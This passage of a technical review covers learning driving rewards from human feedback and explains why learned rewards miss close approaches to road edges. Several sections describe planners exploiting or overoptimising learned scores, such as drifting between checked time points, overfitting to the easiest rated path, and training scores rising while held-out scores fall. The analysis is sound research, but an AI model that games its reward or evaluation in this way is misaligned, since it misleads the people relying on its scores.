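With a real person supervising, the trained planner reached its destination in 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps, of which the person controlled about 2,900. The next best method reached it in 46% of drives, Expert Intervention Learning in 1%, and the person in 95%. Predicting the path clearly made each takeover more useful, but a planner that fails about a quarter of the time is still far less reliable than a motorway merge requires.

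Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the supervisor always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately. They ran all their experiments in simulation, and most used an automated supervisor that took over whenever the predicted path contained a crash or left the road, or when the car was too slow. This supervisor is never distracted or late, and some of its takeovers are unrelated to danger.

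A simpler prediction, which assumed that all other vehicles stood still, did almost as well as a full simulation, with 78% success against 81% under the automated supervisor. That may not hold for merging, because the simpler prediction would treat a car approaching quickly from behind in the target lane as stationary. A display based on that prediction would give the supervisor no early warning of the car.

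### Recorded merges and the other driver's caution

Recorded driving has one clear advantage over ratings, which is that the drivers had something to lose. To infer a reward from their actions, inverse reinforcement learning commonly uses this formula:

P(action) = exp(λ × Q(action)) / sum of exp(λ × Q) over all available actions

Here Q is the total reward a driver can expect after taking the action, and λ describes how reliably the driver picks the best action. The formula closely resembles Bradley–Terry, but it compares the recorded action with all the driver's alternatives rather than with one rejected clip.

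In a merge, Q depends on what the driver expects the other driver to do. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) models this expectation with levels of reasoning. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects, a level-1 driver plans as if the others were at level 0, and so on. The algorithm estimates each driver's level along with the reward weights.

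They applied it to forced merges from INTERACTION, a dataset of real traffic, using 30 interactions for training and 15 for testing. The reward had three features, one each for progress, comfort and safety. The safety feature measured distance to other road users, up to a preset safe distance. For comparison, they fitted rewards under two simpler assumptions about how drivers reason.

| Assumption about the drivers | Merging driver's learned priorities | Priorities of the driver with right of way | Correct predictions of who yields |
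|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of reasoning differ and the algorithm infers them | Balance of progress, comfort and safety | Progress and comfort | 93% |
| Everyone reasons one step ahead | Safety and comfort | Safety and comfort | 73% |
| Each driver responds to the other's known path | Safety and comfort | Sometimes safety, sometimes progress | 60% |

Tian and colleagues conclude from the first row that drivers with right of way tend to shift responsibility for safety to those without it. This fits everyday experience, and that row's model predicted the test merges best. But in the other rows, which come from the same recordings, the driver with right of way has quite different priorities. The test also covered only 15 interactions at a single merging location, so the finding is plausible but not firmly established.

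If it is right, reusing the learned reward creates a problem. The driver could keep going because the merging driver was prepared to brake, so a low safety weight doesn't mean the driver was indifferent to a crash. An automated car with the same weights would rely on other drivers to be just as cautious, even when they aren't. The simulated merges by Kruse and colleagues showed how often that can end in hard braking.

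The reward also had no separate feature for distance to the road edge. Some recorded drivers may well have slowed or waited to keep clear of the edge, but the algorithm could only attribute this to progress, comfort or distance from other road users.

Recordings also mix cautious and aggressive drivers. Suppose half the drivers merge only into gaps of at least 3 seconds and the other half accept gaps of 1 second. A single reward fitted to both groups will again be a compromise, and it will depend on the proportion of each group in the recordings rather than on which gap is safe.

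### Can a crowd's preferences recover safety?

Pooled feedback may well work better than these problems suggest. People want different things from a car, but nearly all of them want to avoid a crash. If they share safety standards despite having different goals, a large enough set of comparisons should show it.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, assume that each person's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared part. The shared part deducts a penalty K for every unsafe moment and is otherwise zero. Suppose each clip has L moments and the personal part is between −M and M points at each moment. If K is greater than 2 × L × M, the penalty for one unsafe moment outweighs any difference in the personal part, so everyone prefers every safe clip to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a reward fitted to unlimited comparisons from such people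 will also rank every safe clip above every unsafe one.

Adding this reward to the reward for a new task can still go wrong, because the learned reward also contains people's personal goals. If one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned ranking becomes identical to that group's. Lin and Brown therefore use the comparisons to learn a range of skills, each matching what some of the people prefer. A second planner then chooses among these skills for the new task. It receives no safety reward, but all of the skills should already be safe.

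They tested two versions of the method in six simulated environments, none of which involved driving on roads. The table gives averages across the six. A task score of 1 means the same task performance as a planner trained with the true safety signal, and an unsafe behaviour score of 1 means the same level of unsafe behaviour as a planner trained on the task alone.

| Training | Task score | Unsafe behaviour |
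|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Equal mix of task reward and crowd reward | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Choosing among learned skills (two versions) | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |
| True safety signal | 1.00 | 0.01 |

These reductions are large, and they held up when one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as each of the others. They varied across the six environments, though. In one with hazards at random locations, the two versions still had 17% and 7% of the unsafe behaviour of the planner trained on the task alone. Both versions reduced unsafe behaviour to zero in the environment most similar to keeping within a border, where an agent had to run between two lines without crossing them.

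The method worked even when its guarantee did not apply. In the running environment, clips had 64 steps and the personal reward could reach 1 point per step, so the proof requires K to be above 128. Lin and Brown used a K of 10 because larger penalties made it harder for their agents to explore.

Other conditions also favoured the method. A computer generated the preference labels from the true rewards, so every simulated person recognised every unsafe moment. Unsafe examples were plentiful because half the training run that produced the clips ignored safety. When Lin and Brown randomly flipped some of the labels, safety got worse while task performance hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only task performance could miss the problem. Safety also suffered when they grouped fewer comparisons from each person. The method then sometimes had only two unsafe clips to compare and learned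 to treat the less unsafe one as desirable. Similarly, a rater who must choose between two merges near a barrier can end up endorsing one of them.

The assumption that raters share a standard is probably the hardest to meet for merging and overtaking. People largely agree about collisions, but in the chained-question study described earlier (Basu), they differed widely in how much they cared about distance from the road boundaries. Lin and Brown conclude that when people share a measure of danger but tolerate different amounts of it, they all reject only what exceeds the most tolerant person's limit. If three raters object to passing within 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 metres of the boundary, all three will reject a pass at 0.2 metres, but the first will not reject one at 0.4. The running environment did not test this either, because it penalised the agent for crossing a line but not for coming close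 to it.

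## How a learned reward can miss close approaches to the road edge

Suppose a developer wants a learned reward to score a merge that stays 60 centimetres from the road edge above the same merge at 5 centimetres. The reward may fail to do this even if the raters are careful. The comparisons may include no close approaches to the edge, or the developer may have removed such clips before anyone saw them. The reward may lack a feature that distinguishes the two merges. Even with the right feature, training may fit the raters' choices to another difference between the clips, such as speed. These problems need different remedies, and collecting more comparisons solves only some of them.

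### Too few examples

Say the developer collects 2,000 comparisons, which use 4,000 different clips, and one clip in 10,000 shows a close border approach. (That rate is only an illustration.) If the developer draws the clips independently and at random from ordinary driving, the expected number of close approaches is 4,000 / 10,000 = 0.4. The chance that there are none is:

(1 − 1/10,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67

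The developer would need about 30,000 clips, or 15,000 comparisons of two clips each, for a 95% chance of including even one close approach to the road edge. One example may not improve the learned reward much, since the rater might prefer the close approach for being faster.

Developers usually check a learned reward by its accuracy on pairs kept out of training, but this check would miss the gap because only about 0.02% of random test pairs contain a close approach. A reward that got all of those pairs wrong and every other pair right would still score about 99.98%. With 1,000 test pairs, there is an 82% chance that none contains a close approach, and the same reward would then score 100%. Developers are therefore unlikely to find the fault unless they test for it specifically.

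Real clips are rarely independent, because several may come from the same drive and close approaches probably cluster in places such as badly laid out roadworks. Clustering leaves the average at 0.4 but makes it more likely that a given dataset contains no close approaches.

With active methods, the size of the pool matters more than the number of questions. A pool of 100,000 random clips would contain ten close approaches on average, and an active method could pick them out if the reward has a feature for the road edge and the weight on that feature is still uncertain. If a simulator generates the clips, the rate of close approaches on real roads no longer matters. Bıyık, for example, used a database of 10,000 randomly generated questions in one driving experiment, and a random path probably strays towards the road edge far more often than a human driver does.

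Generated clips can also leave gaps in coverage. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict driving scenes, describes collisions and near misses as extremely rare in driving logs. It also warns that a generator steered towards danger may keep producing a narrow subset of dangerous cases. *DriveReward* (2026), a dataset for training driving rewards, includes synthetic traffic violations to make up for the shortage. Synthetic examples help with close approaches to the road edge only if some of them involve the edge, and even a large set of near misses could consist entirely of other cars cutting in.

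### Filtered questions

Developers sometimes remove dangerous clips on purpose. Basu and colleagues discarded reward functions that encouraged crashing and kept 19 plausible ones, which they combined with 40 simulated situations to generate 7,000 questions. This was reasonable, but it limited the questions to a small set of driving styles. If each reward function had one best trajectory per situation, all 7,000 questions drew on only 760 clips.

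A filter like this can hide how much people care about staying away from the road edge. Suppose every reward function that passes the filter keeps the car at least 0.5 metres from the edge. Raters then never see a car 5 centimetres from the edge, however many questions they answer, so the learned reward's score for that distance is an extrapolation.

The extrapolation can be badly wrong even when the reward predicts the answers well. For example, suppose an edge feature shrinks exponentially with distance, falling by a factor of about 2.7 every 20 centimetres. If two clips differ only in their margins, 60 and 90 centimetres, a weight of −1 on this feature predicts that people choose the wider margin 51% of the time, and a weight of −10 predicts 60%. It would take many answers to tell those weights apart. At 5 centimetres, however, the smaller weight deducts 0.8 points and the larger one deducts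 7.8.

Raters can also filter the data themselves. In the lane-change study, they tended to avoid labelling potential collisions. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, simulated a rater who skipped any pair in which both clips scored below a threshold. The resulting reward was at least as accurate on test pairs as one learned from a rater who answered everything perfectly, but the robot trained on it performed far worse. The tasks involved robots rather than cars, but the result probably applies to driving too, because when a rater skips a pair of bad merges, the reward can't learn from that pair which merge was worse.

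### A missing or badly shaped feature

A designer whose reward already measures distance from the lane centre may leave out distance from the road edge, since a car in the centre of its lane is usually clear of the edge. The table shows how this and other substitutes can fail for a car 1.8 metres wide.

| What the reward measures | Merge with a 5 cm margin | Merge with a 60 cm margin |
|---|---|---|
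| Distance from the lane centre | 0.3 m, in a lane 2.5 m wide | 0.3 m, in a lane 3.6 m wide |
| Whether the car crosses the border | No | No |
| Average distance to the border over 5 seconds | 0.815 m (0.9 m for 4.5 seconds, then 0.05 m for 0.5 seconds) | 0.6 m (steady throughout) |
| Shortfall below a safe value of 0.5 m | 0.45 m | 0 m |

Distance from the lane centre is an unreliable measure of closeness to the road edge where the lane narrows, as a merging lane does near its end. A penalty for crossing the edge is the same for a near miss as for a merge that stays well clear, and thresholds in benchmark scores can also hide this difference. Average distance from the edge is worse than no measure at all here, because it favours the merge that came within 5 centimetres of the border. The shortfall below a safe distance, calculated from the smallest distance during the merge, ranks the merges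 correctly, although a realistic safe distance would have to depend on speed.

If a reward only registers whether the car crosses the border, better raters can't teach it to prefer a wider margin. Suppose the reward is 2 × progress minus 100 points for crossing the border. The merge with the 5-centimetre margin has a progress of 1.0 and scores 2.0, while the one with the 60-centimetre margin has a progress of 0.95 and scores 1.9. A rater sees how close the faster merge came to the border and picks the slower one. With the update rule from the earlier merge example and a step size of 1, the crossing weight changes by 0.525 × (0 − 0) = 0, because neither merge crosses the border. The progress weight changes by 0.525 × (0.95 − 1.0), or about −0.03. The rater objected to the margin, but the update only lowers the weight on progress. After enough such answers, the car would merge more slowly everywhere,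 even where it had plenty of room, and the reward would still not penalise a 5-centimetre margin.

Neural networks have the same problem when their inputs leave out information they need. Katz and colleagues gave their network the car's sideways position, which is enough to work out the distance to the edge on their one simulated road but would not be enough on roads of different widths.

Tien and colleagues used a learned reward to train robots to feed a person. In one version of the task, the robots succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe everything the preferences depended on, but only 4% of the time when it could not observe the food. In the second case, the robots brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled what was on it. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so that information was needed to learn the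 reward but not to do the task. Likewise, a planner's inputs may be enough for staying clear of a barrier but not for learning how much people mind being near one.

A reward model may also fail to learn a feature when it has all the measurements needed to compute it. In a task where a robot scratches an itch, Tien and colleagues gave the reward model everything it needed to tell whether a scratch had happened, but it never learned to combine those inputs. Performance improved sharply once they added a single input that indicated a successful scratch. This is a good reason to calculate the border margin explicitly rather than rely on a network to derive it from the positions of the car and the road.

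### The wrong explanation for a safe choice

Even with the right inputs, a learned reward may give weight to something that merely accompanies safe driving, which researchers call *causal confusion*. If drivers who keep away from the barrier also tend to drive slowly, a reward for low speed and a reward for distance from the barrier will predict many of the same answers.

In their main experiments, Tien and colleagues had a computer compare clips of simulated robots using a known true reward. They fitted a neural network reward to 52,326 comparisons, trained a robot on it, and counted how often the robot succeeded.

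| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on test pairs | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the robot trained on it than to the more successful robot trained on the true reward. The failures therefore came from the reward, not from poor training of the robot.

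The feeding task shows how this can happen. Nearly all the clips showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front, so moving it backwards relative to the person's face almost always brought it closer. The reward model learned to score the direction of movement instead of the distance, so it gave an even higher score to a spoon that went past the mouth and behind the person's head.

A similar error could occur in driving. In Britain, a car joining a motorway moves to the right, away from the hard shoulder. If the comparisons consist mostly of merges, moving right is nearly the same as moving away from the border, so a reward that adds 1 point per metre to the right would fit the raters' answers well. During an overtake beside the central barrier, however, the same reward would score a 5-centimetre margin 0.55 points higher than a 60-centimetre one.

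More data did not reliably help in these three tasks. The figures in the table come from the largest of three datasets, and when the simulated rater made mistakes, adding more comparisons appeared to make the results worse. Tien and colleagues also repeatedly asked about the robot's latest behaviour and retrained, but the reward still predicted the answers well while the robot did badly. Removing irrelevant inputs helped considerably in the reaching task but not in the feeding task, where the true reward also used the misleading input.

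More comparisons did make the learned reward roughly match the true one in a fourth task, where a simulated animal had to run and the true reward depended almost entirely on its speed. Merging is probably more like the three harder tasks, because the value of a merge depends on several things, including speed, gaps, courtesy and road borders.

### Asking about imagined danger

If nobody wants to record dangerous driving, a system can ask about imagined driving instead. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST that does this. It first learns from recorded behaviour to predict what happens after each action. It then generates imagined clips of four kinds:

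- clips whose reward is most uncertain
- clips that differ most from those already labelled
- clips that the current reward model scores very low
- clips that the current reward model scores very high

The user labels each moment as good, neutral or unsafe. Low-scoring clips supply the dangerous examples that ordinary data lack. High-scoring clips can expose causal confusion, because the user will label a merge unsafe if the car scrapes along a barrier, even when the learned reward scores it highly.

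Reddy and colleagues tested this on a simple navigation task with a goal in one corner of a square and a trap near the opposite one. The agent started far from the trap during training and close to it in the test. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Two methods that collected feedback only on places the agent had visited detected none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The comparison favours ReQueST because the researchers designed the task so that the other methods would rarely encounter the trap, and they used a simulated user. But developers face roughly the same situation when their recordings contain no close approaches to the road edge.

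*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) later tested ReQueST in a three-dimensional environment and reported about a tenth of the unsafe behaviour that reinforcement learning typically requires. The method still assumes that people can recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe situations, but they may not be able to see a 5-centimetre margin in a small or blurry clip.

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) let a person create the imagined clips. They first trained a *world model*, a simulator learned from recordings, on 600 drives in a racing game. A person then drove in this simulator for ten episodes of about 30 seconds and was free to leave the road on purpose. For each pair of short clips from these drives, the person said whether each clip was safe, and gave a preference only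 if both were safe.

If only one clip was safe, the training target was a probability of 1 that the safe clip was better. If both were safe, the target was 0.75 for the preferred clip, which corresponds to a reward lead of 1.1 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. No finite lead gives a probability of exactly 1, so widening the gap between a safe and an unsafe clip always brings the reward closer to the target. Kazantzidis and colleagues offer a proof that this makes the reward prioritise safety. Their argument shows that safety answers have a stronger effect on the reward during training, but it does not guarantee that every safe clip will outscore every unsafe one.

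After 500 questions, cars that used this reward spent significantly less time on the grass or kerb than cars that used plain preferences, whether or not the plain version let people call two clips equal (p = 0.02 and p = 0.004). Plain preferences had no obvious effect on safety compared with simple labels of good, neutral and unsafe. The safer cars slowed down for bends and made less progress. Asking about safety added less than a second to the average question, which seems a small drawback.

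The test counted contact with the grass or kerb, not closeness to it. When a second person labelled the clips, the resulting car never touched the grass or kerb in its test drives, so it was perfectly safe by this measure, but it approached the edge slightly more often than the first person's car. Kazantzidis and colleagues think this was because the second person treated most borderline cases as safe, whereas the first marked them unsafe or skipped them.

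When both raters answered a pair that included an unsafe clip, they disagreed only 2% of the time. But they both skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, and the cases they found debatable included driving close to the grass and taking a bend close to the kerb. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence that they agree about close approaches to the road edge. A developer could reduce this problem by giving raters a minimum distance from the edge and showing them the measured distance.

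A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, and raters could say which hazard made a clip unsafe. Small changes in the training targets had large effects. When the target was 1 for answers about grass and 0.95 for answers about potholes, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. With the targets swapped, it kept well clear of potholes, even if that meant driving on the grass. The effects may have been so large because a target of 0.95 corresponds to a lead of 2.9 points, while a target of 1 corresponds to an unlimited lead. An overtaking car faces the same kind of trade-off when giving a cyclist more room takes it closer to the far edge of the road.

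Ordinary preferences also helped with safety in this version, because raters disliked clips in which the car headed towards an obstacle, even if it didn't hit anything before the clip ended. Giving these preferences less weight could therefore remove useful information about close approaches.

Driving in a learned simulator addresses both the shortage of examples and the filtering of questions, because a person can seek out situations that the recordings lack. However, the simulator needs some recordings of failures, or of controlled tests that come near them, before it can generate others realistically. It can also be inaccurate. Kazantzidis and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining contact with the grass or kerb happened because their simulator reproduced the kerb poorly. For a hazard such as a cliff, they suggest treating positions near the edge as unsafe, so that nobody has to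 record a fall. The same approach would suit a barrier.

The other limit is that causal confusion can persist. The cars still drove well when Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the colour of either the grass or the road, but did much worse when they changed both. They think the reward had linked grey with road and green with grass. A reward that recognises a motorway's edge mainly by surface colour could fail in a similar way at roadworks.

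### Labelling the reasons for a choice

Asking raters why they chose a clip is a more direct way to deal with causal confusion. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains a reward model to connect clips with people's short written reasons for their choices. It reports significantly less causal confusion than with existing methods. If a rater preferred one merge because "it stayed further from the barrier", that reason would rule out the explanation that they only liked its lower speed.

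In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to reach a goal in an off-road simulator while avoiding stationary obstacles. People answered 350 comparisons and ticked one or more reasons for each choice from a fixed set of labels, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness". A small neural network then learned to predict both the choice and the reasons.

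The researchers also tested *regularisation*, which here penalised rewards that were very large or changed abruptly from one moment to the next. They added each learned reward, with a weight of 0.2, to a hand-written reward that penalised collisions and closeness to obstacles. Three judges then chose between matched pairs of paths without knowing which method had produced each path.

| What the learned reward used | Obstacle clearance | Reached the goal safely | Preferred by judges |
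|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 1.78 | 65% | 23% |
| Preferences and reasons | 2.01 | 68% | 67% |
| Preferences and regularisation | 2.05 | 82% | 82% |
| All three | 2.18 | 73% | 80% |

Asking people for reasons as well as preferences clearly worked better than asking for preferences alone, but regularisation did about as well without the extra questions. Combining reasons with regularisation gave the widest clearance, by a small margin, but a lower success rate than regularisation alone. On this evidence, a developer should try regularisation first and then check whether adding reasons helps.

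The design may also limit how much the reasons can help. The network predicts rewards and reasons from the same internal representation, but through separate outputs, so it could predict "safe clearance" correctly while still basing the reward on speed. Reasons also can't supply a missing measurement, although they could reveal that one is missing. If raters keep choosing "too close to the edge" and the network can't predict when they will, the developer should check whether any input measures the distance to the edge.

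### Ranking risks with rules

Another way to address the shortage of human examples is to generate comparisons automatically. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built a planner called DRiF that learns from pairs of locations on a map around the car. A set of rules determines which location in each pair is riskier. The riskiest locations are those that the car and another road user would occupy at the same time, followed by those where their paths conflict at different times, and then those that another road user will occupy.

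The planner is trained to produce risk scores that follow this order, with some space between them, but not to match exact values. This seems to have been a good decision, since the planner completed 75.9% of routes successfully when it learned only the order, compared with 70.5% when it was trained to reproduce the rules' numerical scores.

In the Bench2Drive simulations, DRiF collided on 15.9% of routes, compared with 22.7% for the strongest existing planner tested. Its success rate rose from 57.5% to 70.0% in merging scenarios and from 64.4% to 68.9% in overtaking. Both planners received four frames of sensor data in this comparison. With only one frame, DRiF collided on more routes than the existing planner (25.5% against 20.5%), perhaps because a single frame doesn't show how other vehicles are moving.

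Developers can use the rules to label as many pairs as they want, which addresses the shortage of examples. But DRiF's rankings cover only conflicts with other road users. When nobody else is nearby, the rules provide no basis for ranking a location 5 centimetres from a barrier as riskier than one 60 centimetres away. DRiF learns about the road edge from separate map labels, which mark where the boundary is but not how dangerous it is to drive near it. The labels still help, since route success fell from 75.9% to 60.0% without them. Tian, Liu and colleagues describe their rules as a simplified proof of concept and plan to cover more kinds of risk.

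A rule for the border would be fairly easy to add but much harder to rank among the others. Someone would have to judge whether passing 30 centimetres from a barrier is riskier than passing 1 metre from a cyclist.

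## What planners do when they optimise learned driving scores

A gap in a learned reward does little harm while the reward is only used to grade recorded driving. It can become harmful when a planner trains on the reward, because training makes high-scoring trajectories more common, including any that score highly by mistake.

### Fine-tuning, step by step

Developers usually start with a planner that has learned to imitate recorded human driving, then adjust it. They call this *fine-tuning* or *post-training*. Among the methods that Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, survey, a common one is Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO). It repeats four steps:

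1. Sample several trajectories from the planner for the same scene.
2. Score each trajectory with the reward.
3. Raise the probability of trajectories that score above the group's average, and lower the probability of the rest.
4. Penalise the planner for drifting away from its original behaviour.

The size of each adjustment in step 3 depends on the trajectory's advantage within the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

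Suppose four sampled merges score 9, 7, 7 and 5. The average is 7 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four merges had the same score, the planner would learn nothing from the scene. But if they scored 7.01, 7.00, 7.00 and 6.99, the advantages would be the same as in the first case, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences. A tiny error in a learned reward can therefore change the planner as much as a real difference in safety.

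The drift penalty grows as the new planner's probabilities move away from the original's. It helps preserve ordinary driving skills and keeps the planner closer to the behaviour the reward was fitted to. Developers choose the penalty's strength, and a weak one leaves the planner more room to exploit errors in the reward.

Another method, Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), learns from pairs of trajectories without a separate reward:

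loss = −log σ(*b* × [log(new/old probability of the chosen trajectory) − log(new/old probability of the rejected one)])

σ(*x*) is 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, and *b* is a constant. Before training, the new and old probabilities are equal, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen trajectory and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.22 if *b* is 1.

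*DriveDPO* (2025) builds its preference pairs from rule-based safety scores and similarity to human driving, so a "preference" in these methods isn't always a choice made by a person.

### Teaching a planner to drive aggressively

The Chinese carmaker Li Auto has fine-tuned a planner on the kind of driving problem its customers have, where the car hangs back when the driver would have gone. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) call the method TrajHF in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

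The researchers first tried labelling driving styles by hand, but this was inefficient, so they turned to takeovers. They sorted the takeovers into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", which can be used to write rules or train models that find similar scenes in a much larger collection. Further rules picked out the moments when the car changed speed or direction, and people checked a random sample. The takeovers therefore helped find scenes where style matters, and were not used as a direct penalty for danger.

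The resulting dataset has 4,489 clips of "aggressive" driving, 3,835 of them for training. For each training scene, the planner generates eight trajectories. A trajectory's reward is higher the closer it is to the human driver's, based on the average distance between the two and the distance between their end points, weighted equally. A second term, with a weight of 0.001, encourages the planner to keep giving high probability to what it would have done before.

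Human feedback thus enters through the choice of clips, and nobody compares the planner's trajectories during training. As a result, if the human driver passed 60 centimetres from a barrier, a plan 50 centimetres further away and a plan 50 centimetres closer get the same reward, although the closer one leaves a margin of 10 centimetres. Distance from the recorded path is also a poor guide to driving quality in general. In the comparison of published benchmark results described earlier, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* found only a weak correlation between this distance and closed-loop scores (−0.36, p = 0.43).

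Five professional annotators compared plans from the original and fine-tuned planners on 199 clips, without knowing which was which. They chose the plan that better matched the requested style, or called it a tie. The fine-tuned planner had a better-or-equal rate of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for a planner trained only to imitate the aggressive clips.

This is decent evidence that the style changed, but the size of the change is hard to judge. If half the comparisons were ties and each planner was preferred in half of the rest, both would have a better-or-equal rate of 0.75. The researchers had also picked clips where the original planner clearly departed from the intended style.

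The example plans illustrate the new style. In one scene, with vulnerable road users and a parked vehicle ahead, the original planner tended to follow behind, while the fine-tuned planner used the oncoming lane to go round them, with another vehicle nearby in that lane. In a second scene, the fine-tuned planner passed a vulnerable road user much faster, and in a third it moved left to overtake a slow vehicle. A human driver might reasonably do any of these things, but their safety depends on gaps and clearances that the reward does not measure.

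Fine-tuning also made the planner's proposed plans more alike. On the aggressive test clips, a diversity measure fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With a weight of 0.1 on the term that preserves the original behaviour, diversity stayed at 0.36, but the plans moved less towards the aggressive examples.

The paper reports safety measures for a different model, which learned from the NAVSIM benchmark's data without Li Auto's recordings and chose among 100 candidate plans per scene. It scored 99.3 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, 97.5 for staying on the drivable area and 98.0 for TTC. For the planner fine-tuned on aggressive driving, the paper reports distances from human trajectories, diversity and the annotators' choices, but no collision rate, TTC or border margin. The claim that fine-tuning preserves safety therefore remains untested.

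### How Waymo scores a plan from human ratings

A score based on ratings of several trajectories should be a better target than distance from a single driver's trajectory. The main example is the Rater Feedback Score, which Xu and colleagues created for Waymo's dataset of rare driving situations.

Raters start each of three trajectories at 10 points. They deduct 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They may deduct more when several problems occur together. Under the basic rules, a trajectory loses as many points for a near miss as for one needless brake plus one hesitation.

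The software scores a new plan by checking how close the plan's position is to each rated trajectory after 3 and 5 seconds. Each rated position has a box around it that sets the allowed error. For a car that starts at 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or faster, the box allows a sideways error of 1.0 metre at 3 seconds and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds, and four times as much error lengthways. At very low speeds, these limits are half as large.

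A plan inside the box gets the trajectory's full rating. Outside it, the score falls quickly:

score = rating × 0.1^(error / allowed error − 1)

For example, if a plan at 3 seconds is 1.5 metres to the side of a trajectory rated 10, it scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2, for that time. The software uses the best match among the three rated trajectories, averages the results for the two times, and raises any final score below 4 to 4.

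The boxes work for judging a plan's general intention, since many slightly different paths can be equally good, but they are far too wide for judging how close a plan comes to the edge. Suppose the top-rated trajectory keeps a car in the centre of its lane, 90 centimetres from the edge. A plan that leaves only 5 centimetres still gets the full rating at 3 seconds, and so does one that crosses the edge by 5 centimetres. Because the minimum score is 4, a plan that drives straight into a barrier can also score the same as a harmless plan that resembles none of the rated ones.

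Xu and colleagues had good reason to use raters, because an automatic score may need the exact position of every hazard, which is impractical for something like a flock of birds. It may also penalise a car heavily for going partly off the road, even when this is the best way to avoid an emergency. A rater can recognise such an exception, but converting that judgement into scoring boxes loses much of its detail.

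### Training on the raters' score

*Poutine* (2025) used the Rater Feedback Score as a training reward and raised its planner's test score from 7.91 to 7.99. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) obtained a larger gain with DIAL, also developed at Li Auto. They argue that planners trained by imitation usually sample near-copies of a single manoeuvre, so the reward has few distinct plans to rank. Scoring sixteen similar plans to follow a lorry, for instance, cannot teach the planner whether to overtake it.

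DIAL generates plans for eight intents: cruising, accelerating, slowing down, making a U-turn, and changing lane or turning in either direction. It samples two plans for each intent and compares all sixteen together. Before any reinforcement learning, the best of 128 plans spread across the intents scored 9.14 on average, compared with 8.13 for the recorded human driving. Four existing planners scored below the human driving even with the best of 128 samples.

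Lu and colleagues also found two ways in which a planner could exploit the score:

- **Unscored moments.** The score checks only the positions at 3 and 5 seconds, so the path in between can drift. A merging car could swing towards the barrier at 4 seconds and return by 5 without losing a point.
- **The best match.** The score counts only the best match among the rated trajectories, so a planner can overfit to whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy.

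For training, they checked the position at every whole second from 1 to 5 and replaced the best match with a weighted average over all the rated trajectories. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the planner cannot change them by moving closer to one path. These changes are sensible, but the checks can still miss a brief swerve between two of them.

The best held-out result on the standard score was 7.99 with neither repair. The weighted average alone raised it to 8.15, but the extra checks alone did not improve it (7.97). This is weak evidence on whether the extra checks made the paths safer, because the standard score ignores the moments they were added to cover.

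Only 438 scenes had ratings. Lu and colleagues used 338 for reinforcement learning and held out 100 for testing. They also trained four other planners on the same ratings. The table shows each planner's score before reinforcement learning and its best score on the held-out scenes.

| Planner | 100 held-out scenes | All 438 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| DIAL | 7.70 → 8.21 | 7.37 → 8.63 |
| ReCogDrive | 7.40 → 7.71 | 7.24 → 7.54 |
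| AutoVLA | 6.74 → 6.79 | 6.81 → 6.78 |
| Curious-VLA | 5.81 → 5.95 | 5.83 → 7.16 |
| WAM-Flow | 5.55 → 5.63 | 5.76 → 6.11 |

DIAL gained 0.52 points on held-out scenes but 1.26 on all scenes, most of which it had trained on. If the all-scenes figure is a plain average over the 438 scenes, DIAL's score on the training scenes alone rose by about 1.48, nearly three times the held-out gain. The gap was wider for Curious-VLA, which gained 1.33 on all scenes but only 0.15 on held-out ones. Reporting only the all-scenes score would greatly overstate what these planners had learned.

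The gain on held-out scenes is probably a little optimistic too, because Lu and colleagues used those scenes to choose which version of the planner to report. They did not test the planner in closed loop. Their drift penalty was also weak, at about 0.0004 for a trajectory that became twice as likely, while advantages are typically around 1.

All four variants that sampled all sixteen plans from one intent overoptimised, and their held-out scores eventually fell. When the planner used its own predicted intent, the held-out score peaked at 7.86 and then fell while the training score kept rising to 8.16, so a developer who watched only the training score would have kept optimising.

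### A score made of rules

The most detailed evidence of overoptimisation in driving comes from a score that uses no human feedback. The Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) is the main score in the first version of NAVSIM:

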